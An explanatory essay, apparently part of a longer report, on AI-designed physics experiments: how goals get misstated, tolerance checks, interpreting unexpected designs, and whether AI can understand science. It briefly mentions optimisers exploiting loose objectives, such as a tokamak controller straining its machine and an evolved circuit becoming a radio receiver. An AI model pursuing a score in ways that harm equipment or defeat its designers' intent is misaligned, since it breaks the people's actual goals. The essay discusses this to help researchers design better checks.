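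Researchers can also misstate a goal by choosing a convenient test case. With a looser limit on cell area, Brenner and colleagues' search produced a "tilted waffle" with some walls leaning 19 degrees to the south. The noon sun in Boston is the same angle from the vertical on 21 June, the only day used in the score. In late December, the angle is about 66 degrees. The team chose a single day for illustration, but a homeowner who wants electricity all year would need a different score.

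People can also set too many constraints and exclude useful designs. Krenn assumed that each of MELVIN's crystals would contribute one pair of photons, but he hadn't made this a rule in the program. Such a rule would have excluded the ten-dimensional design that led to path identity. A missing constraint had also let the tokamak controller strain its machine. In both cases, only people who knew the equipment could tell whether the unexpected result was welcome.

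### Designs that need perfect parts

Some designs meet the intended goal in an accurate simulation but fail in practice because real parts differ slightly from ideal ones. Under perfect conditions, Livermore's round implosion released slightly more energy than the egg-shaped one, but the surrogate model predicted that the round one would not ignite if the X-rays were 2% lopsided.

Large mirrors have the same problem. *A matter of perspective* (2025) includes a height map of a 30-centimetre mirror from a current gravitational-wave detector, and the surface is visibly uneven. Light that reflects off a bump travels a shorter distance than the light around it, which distorts the beam. At each reflection, the share of light that leaves the clean beam shape is roughly

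(4πσ/λ)²

where σ is the typical height error and λ is the wavelength. With an error of one nanometre and a wavelength of two micrometres, as planned for LIGO Voyager, this comes to about 40 parts per million. Urania assumed a loss of five parts per million at each element. To stay within that, the surface would have to be accurate to about a third of a nanometre, unless the operators could correct some of the distortion.

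Krenn and colleagues' short cavities also leave little room for error. The team assumed a stability factor of 0.999, and at 1 a cavity can no longer hold the light. An earlier experiment reached -0.99996, which is even closer to the opposite limit, so the assumed value is possible. But a score based on sensitivity alone would not reflect how much harder a cavity is to run at 0.999 than at 0.9.

### Checks and what they miss

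A second, independently written simulator can expose errors in the first. *Fidelity Regret* (2026), a paper on designing genetic circuits, measures the loss from choosing designs with a low-compute simulator, as scored by a better reference model. For example, if the low-compute simulator ranks design A above design B, but the reference model gives A 60 points and B 75, the loss is 15 points. According to the paper, its results hold only for the models and the range of designs it tested.

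That warning matters for design searches, which are meant to explore designs nobody has checked. In *Interferometer responses to gravitational waves*, Bond, Brown and Freise (2013) tested Finesse on mirrors, cavities and a few simple interferometers, because those have exact formulas to compare against, and the results matched. Urania's layouts are far more complicated. Comparing two simulators can also miss errors they share. If both assume perfectly shaped beams, their agreement doesn't show what imperfect beams would do.

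Tolerance analysis changes the parts slightly and recalculates the result. For a planned upgrade of LIGO, *Optimizing Gravitational-Wave Detector Design for Squeezed Light* (2022) included this analysis in the design search. For each candidate, the program moves one setting at a time away from its design value and calculates how much of the benefit of squeezed light is lost. It also simulates the control systems that hold five lengths in the detector steady. If it left them out, changing one part would shift those lengths, and the design would look more fragile than it is.

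Changing one setting at a time can miss errors that cause harm only in combination. With 50 settings, there are already 1,225 pairs to test. The analysis also covers only imperfections that someone has listed, and Bird and Layzell were unlikely to have listed the computers in their laboratory.

When people disagree about how much one goal is worth compared with another, a program can plot a trade-off curve. A design belongs on the curve if no other design is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Of the four solar structures, only the open cube is not on the curve, because another structure collects more energy with the same cell area. Between one unit of area and three, each added unit gains about 49 points of energy, but between three and five it gains only about 16. A buyer can see this before deciding how much cells are worth, and stellarator designers can compare their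 own trade-offs in the same way.

The curve shows the best designs the search found, which may not be the best possible. When Brenner and colleagues allowed up to 20 units of cell area, the best structure scored 229, slightly less than the 230 they had already found with five. They suggest that this hints at a physical ceiling. There may be one, but the drop shows only that the search missed a better design, since the five-unit structure also satisfies the looser limit.

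Building the experiment in stages offers the strongest protection, because real equipment includes the effects that everyone forgot. Max Planck Research (2024), the Max Planck Society's magazine, wrote that someone first has to show in practice that unexpected effects don't cancel the advantage of the gravitational-wave designs, and that people are cautious about radical ideas when an experiment costs billions. A team could test one new principle in a tabletop experiment, then build a larger version with suspended mirrors, and only then change a detector.

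However, a small prototype can't show problems that appear only at full size, and a test result can depend on the laboratory where the test was run. The accidental radio receiver was real hardware and passed its test. The oscilloscope revealed what the circuit was doing because it measured something that the score did not.

### How much of the goal people can hand over

In the Max Planck Research article, Krenn and Florian Marquardt, a theorist at the same institute, discuss what an artificial physicist would need. Marquardt's example is the search for a superconductor that works at room temperature. An artificial physicist would have to come up with this question on its own, rather than being given it, and judge it important. That would require knowing why people want to transport electricity without losses, which depends on society as well as physics. Marquardt also doubts that human priorities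 in research are "really so objective".

Smidt (2026), who works on machine learning for physics at MIT, argues in *Physics Is Different* that the tools that succeed will strengthen human judgment. She thinks current models that guide experiments explore what physicists can already measure but don't help them recognise what else they could measure. But she expects AI to help reframe questions in future, for example by revealing hidden assumptions.

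Reed and colleagues base their case on responsibility. Most journals accept only human authors, so a person has to be accountable for the finding. This argument doesn't depend on how good the agents are, because even an agent that chose better questions than a professor couldn't take responsibility for a wrong answer.

Others point to what agents have already done. AI-Mandel drafted its own ideas for quantum experiments, and physicists turned two of them into papers. Dharna and colleagues describe the AI Scientist, a system for machine-learning research that wrote hundreds of papers in about a week. One paper proposed a way to study why neural networks sometimes suddenly begin to generalise long after memorising their training data. Months later, human researchers who had independently reached essentially the same idea published a deeper study of it.

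Krenn said in 2024 that AI could already generate ideas, and he was confident that within a few years it would supply the key idea for a Nobel Prize. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, went further at a conference in Denver in March 2026, predicting on a slide that AI will keep getting better at physics and that "we will not" (Chua, 2026, *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*).

These examples are good evidence that agents can propose questions worth asking, but weaker evidence that they can choose among them. People picked out AI-Mandel's best ideas, and one match among hundreds of AI Scientist papers is little evidence about the rest. Jeff Clune, who noticed the match, also helped create the AI Scientist and co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*. A fairer test would be to have an agent rank its ideas in advance, then check whether the ones it ranked highest proved the most fruitful.

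Sarah Demers, who chairs the physics department at Yale, is leading work on the American Physical Society's AI policy statement, expected around spring 2027. In Quanta Magazine's interview *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026), she declines to give a fixed list of the skills physicists should keep. Some American doctoral programmes once required students to read German because important papers were written in it. She thinks some of today's requirements may disappear in the same way.

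Demers is firmer about checking results. She says physicists who sign a paper are responsible for what is in it, and need a way to validate a model's output even if they don't understand every detail of the model. She also wants them to stay sceptical and credit ideas correctly. A new undergraduate in her group might once have taken five months to produce a first meaningful plot. If AI shortens that, she would like students to spend the time saved learning which questions are interesting and how to answer them.

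Judgment comes from experience, and researchers gained some of that experience by doing the slow work. Demers has heard from colleagues that experts find language models useful for refining ideas, but she considers this risky for beginners, who may not notice when a model makes a mistake. As a graduate student, she often had to ask other people how things worked. She found it humiliating, but the conversations taught her to make connections.

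Demers has never typed anything into ChatGPT or Claude, so her view of them comes from colleagues and from reading. She does not oppose using AI in experiments, and her group has funding to try AI agents on Mu2e, the search for muons that turn into electrons. Physicists had already chosen the question, but the agents could help set the strength of the magnetic fields, the running time and the position of the target.

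## Working out why an unexpected design works

Physicists can confirm that a design works long before they can explain it. Sören Arlt, then a student of Krenn's, used PyTheus to look for a better way to entangle photons that had never interacted. The design it produced looked nothing like the standard method, and Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he "was convinced that it must be wrong". A separate mathematical analysis showed that the design was right, and the Nanjing team later built it.

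Researchers can check a design by calculating or measuring what it does, and a computer can do the calculation even when nobody understands the layout. To explain the design, they have to find the feature that produces the effect. They may then be able to use that idea to design a different experiment without a new search. Krenn told Scientific American that once his group understood one of MELVIN's solutions, it was "immediately able to generalize" it. Path identity began as an attempt to explain a single odd design.

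### What counts as understanding

Philosophers have disagreed about whether understanding matters to science at all. Carl Hempel considered it subjective, a psychological by-product of research. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, use a more practical account by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. It has two criteria:

- Scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it.
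- A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms without doing an exact calculation.

For example, a physicist who understands the two-mirror cavity knows without calculating that better mirrors will make it more sensitive and harder to hold steady.

Krenn and colleagues chose this account because anyone can test it by looking at what scientists can do. A program that found the best battery material yet could transform the industry, but the discovery would not count as understanding if chemists couldn't use the underlying principle elsewhere without a computer. They say much the same of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but does not directly explain its predictions.

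The criteria do not require the theory to be true, and Krenn and colleagues explicitly leave that question aside. That omission matters when the theory is meant to explain an expensive instrument. A physicist could reason fluently with either explanation of the broadband gravitational-wave design, the one on Caltech's web page or the better-supported rival in the paper.

### Microscope, muse and agent

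Krenn and colleagues also asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them come up with new ideas. They used the answers and the literature to describe three roles for AI, which can overlap.

A program acts as a "computational microscope" when it shows people something that experiments can't yet observe. For example, simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein changed how biologists think about the sugar molecules attached to it. Urania's developers used their simulator similarly, to trace quantum noise through a finished detector design.

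A program acts as a source of inspiration when it produces something surprising and people work out the idea behind it. In one case, chemists calculated how ammonia (NH₃) behaves under high pressure. They expected a dense crystal of ordinary ammonia but found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, familiar from acid-base chemistry. The idea now helps with other materials under pressure without any simulation. Most of the successes in experimental design, including path identity, are of this kind.

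As an agent of understanding, an AI would grasp the new idea itself. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues found no example of such an AI. They proposed that an AI would qualify if it could recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context, or if it could transfer its understanding to a human expert.

Krenn and colleagues turned the second condition into a test. A human or AI teacher explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions them separately. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the teacher has understood the theory. They admit that the test won't always give a clear result. For example, a slow student could make a good teacher fail.

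*Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) raises the question of whether an AI has to understand anything itself to bring new understanding to people. MELVIN suggests that it doesn't, since the program had no concept of interference, but its users still arrived at one by using it.

AI has come much closer to the third role since 2022. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test by the theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague, who collected unpublished research problems that each take leading physicists about a day. In preliminary results in September 2026, the best models solved about 60% of the problems. By the time the set was complete, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%. In July, the theorist Marquardt announced SciExplorer, an agent that explores an unfamiliar simulated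 system, forms hypotheses, runs numerical experiments and settles on a model.

Solving an unpublished problem means using a theory in a new context, so Raju's result is good evidence for that part of the first condition. The result doesn't show whether the model could have predicted the answer without the full calculation, or whether a physicist would learn a new idea from it.

### Taking a design apart

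The most direct way to interpret a design is to remove parts and see when the performance drops. Here is an invented example with four photon paths, a, b, c and d. The goal is the GHZ state |0000⟩ + |1111⟩, and a search has returned seven crystals:

```
1   a–b   both photons in mode 0        weight  1
2   c–d   both photons in mode 0        weight  1
3   a–c   both photons in mode 1        weight  1
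4   b–d   both photons in mode 1        weight  1
5   c–d   both photons in mode 1        weight  1
6   a–d   a in mode 0, d in mode 1      weight  1
7   b–c   b in mode 0, c in mode 1      weight −1
```

An event counts only if every path receives one photon. Four pairs of crystals can do this:

```
1 and 2   give   +|0000⟩
3 and 4   give   +|1111⟩
1 and 5   give   +|0011⟩
6 and 7   give   −|0011⟩
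```

The last two cancel, so the design produces exactly the right state. That completes the check, but it is still unclear why anyone would need seven crystals. Removing them gives these fidelities:

| Removed | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Crystal 1 | 0.25 |
| Crystal 2, 3 or 4 | 0.50 |
| Crystal 5, 6 or 7 | 0.67 |
| Crystals 5 and 6 together | 1 |

Crystals 5, 6 and 7 can all be removed, because they only cancel an error that they create themselves. Once 5 and 6 are gone, crystal 7 has no other crystal to pair with, so it can be removed too. Removing one crystal at a time doesn't show this, because every crystal then appears to matter.

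Testing pairs solves the problem here, but Urania's four-by-four grid has up to 47,895 pairs of settings. A better method is to let the program readjust the remaining parts after each removal. Without crystal 5, it could turn crystal 6 down to zero and restore the fidelity to 1. This method requires a new optimisation for every part the physicists try to remove.

Swapping parts also helps. Putting Voyager's laser arrangement back into the broadband gravitational-wave design did not change the response, so the physicists could look elsewhere for the explanation.

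### Redrawing, comparing and reading

In a drawing, the four remaining crystals form a ring, a–b–d–c–a, with alternating modes, like the language model's GHZ designs. Photons fill every path only when every second crystal in the ring produces a pair, so the photons always have the same mode.

With this explanation, a physicist can predict a good deal without calculating, which makes the design intelligible by de Regt and Dieks's standard. Weakening crystal 1 will make |0000⟩ rarer but will never produce a result in which the photons differ. A ring of six or eight paths will also work, but a ring of five won't, because the photons come in pairs.

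Max Planck Research prints three four-photon experiments with visibly different arrangements of sources and detectors, and one square graph that describes them all. The same graph fits all three because it omits details such as path lengths and optical losses. Physicists can therefore use it to explain the state, but not to tell whether the equipment will stay aligned. Other kinds of experiment would need their own drawings, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for a particle detector.

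Comparing solutions of different sizes can reveal a rule that is hard to see in a single solution. If searches for four, six and eight photons all return alternating rings, the rule is easy to guess. But a guess can fail at the next size, as Krenn's group found when it expected five-dimensional GHZ states from six photons. For the ring, the argument about every second crystal justifies the rule for all even sizes.

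Physicists can also ask for the rule directly, as code. Krenn, in a release on the news service idw, complains that AI systems "usually deliver their solutions without explaining how they work", and meta-design is his group's remedy. Code for the ring could be as short as this:

```
for i in range(n):
    crystal(i, (i + 1) % n, mode = i % 2)
```

The % sign gives the remainder after division, so the last crystal connects back to path 0 and the modes alternate. The program works for every even n. With n = 2, it places two crystals that emit into the same two paths, which gives an ordinary entangled pair.

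A readable result does not always explain why it works, though. The physicist Kyle Cranmer and his collaborators used machine learning to find a formula for the density of clumps of dark matter. The formula is readable and fits the data better than a human-made one. "But it's lacking the story about how you get there," Cranmer told Quanta Magazine.

### Adhikari's alien things

The gravitational-wave team had no existing drawing that would make its designs clear. At first the program could propose detectors hundreds of kilometres long with thousands of elements. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that people could not really understand the results, which looked like "alien things or AI things", with no sense of symmetry or beauty.

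The designs were still hard to understand after they had been cleaned up. Adhikari said that if his students had brought him the tidier version, he would have called it ridiculous, although it was clearly effective. The team spent months on analysis before connecting the extra ring with the old Russian work on quantum noise. The explanation used known physics, which was hard to recognise in an unfamiliar layout.

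The German magazine Spektrum writes in the summary of its article *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* (AI designs experiments that no human understands any more) that nobody understands why the design works. That does not match Adhikari's account or the team's paper, which gives a detailed explanation.

Other designs may stay hard to explain even after physicists have confirmed that they should work. According to KopalniaWiedzy.pl's report on the *Nature* review, scientists thus have the extra task of finding out what they can learn from the computer.

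### Whether anyone has to understand the instrument

Some physicists would be content with an instrument that works, even if they didn't know why. The theorist David Sutherland, quoted in Malone's Physics World essay *AI's black box problem* (2026), considers reproducibility more important than interpretability. Another theorist, Admir Greljo, argues that people could check a fully autonomous AI scientist by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. Particle physicists already depend on machine learning that is hard to interpret. According to a review that Malone cites, measurements of the Higgs boson's decays would have needed 15% to 125% more data to reach the same sensitivity without it.

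Sutherland and Greljo discuss AI that analyses data or does research, but their argument is, if anything, stronger for optical layouts. Nobody can say what most of the numbers in a large neural network do. In an optical layout, each mirror obeys known physics, and a simulator can calculate the light at any point, so all that is missing is a short explanation of why the layout works. Operators can also calibrate the finished instrument, for example by moving a mirror a known distance and comparing the reading with that distance.

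But a calibration covers only the conditions in which it was done. Suppose a physicist tests the seven-crystal design, finds that the four photons always agree, and starts taking data. Overnight, the phase of crystal 7 drifts by 30 degrees, a twelfth of a wavelength. The two |0011⟩ contributions no longer cancel, and the photons disagree in about 12% of events. A physicist who didn't know about the cancellation could mistake this for a real effect. Knowing about it, they would have watched for |0011⟩ from the start or built the four-crystal version, which can't fail in this way.

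On an optical table, the physicist could repeat the calibration every hour, so not knowing why the design works is tolerable. But a kilometre-long detector can't be fully tested until it has been paid for. With an explanation, the team knows which effect to test in a smaller laboratory before building the detector. This practical argument for understanding seems decisive for large instruments.

Krenn has a more fundamental objection to unexplained designs. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, in which Krenn says that physics will probably soon have computer solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.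 Smidt likewise writes that the goal of explaining the natural world unifies physics.

But explaining the natural world is different from explaining the instrument used to study it. Galileo saw Jupiter's moons in January 1610, a year before Kepler published an account of how a telescope's lenses work together. Astronomers might still learn a great deal about neutron stars from a detector that nobody could fully explain, provided they had measured its response well. The Living Library, introducing Huckins's book, points out that insisting on explanations everywhere would mean giving up useful work. Scientists have used AI predictions they can't explain to design drug candidates and to help paralysed people speak again.

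Physicists can still learn some physics from an instrument they haven't explained, but they miss the idea behind its design. If Krenn's group had built MELVIN's ten-dimensional experiment without working out why it worked, it would have had one good source of entangled photons but not the concept of path identity.

Krenn thinks that tools, perhaps AI tools, could break difficult solutions into manageable parts. Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried teaching people through practice instead of explanation. She gave chess grandmasters puzzles based on concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas, though it was hard to tell how completely.

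Physicists could try the same with a detector design. They would guess how removing a mirror or lengthening a cavity changes the sensitivity, then check their guesses with the simulator. Their scores would measure how well they can foresee a design's behaviour without calculating it, which is close to what de Regt and Dieks mean by understanding.
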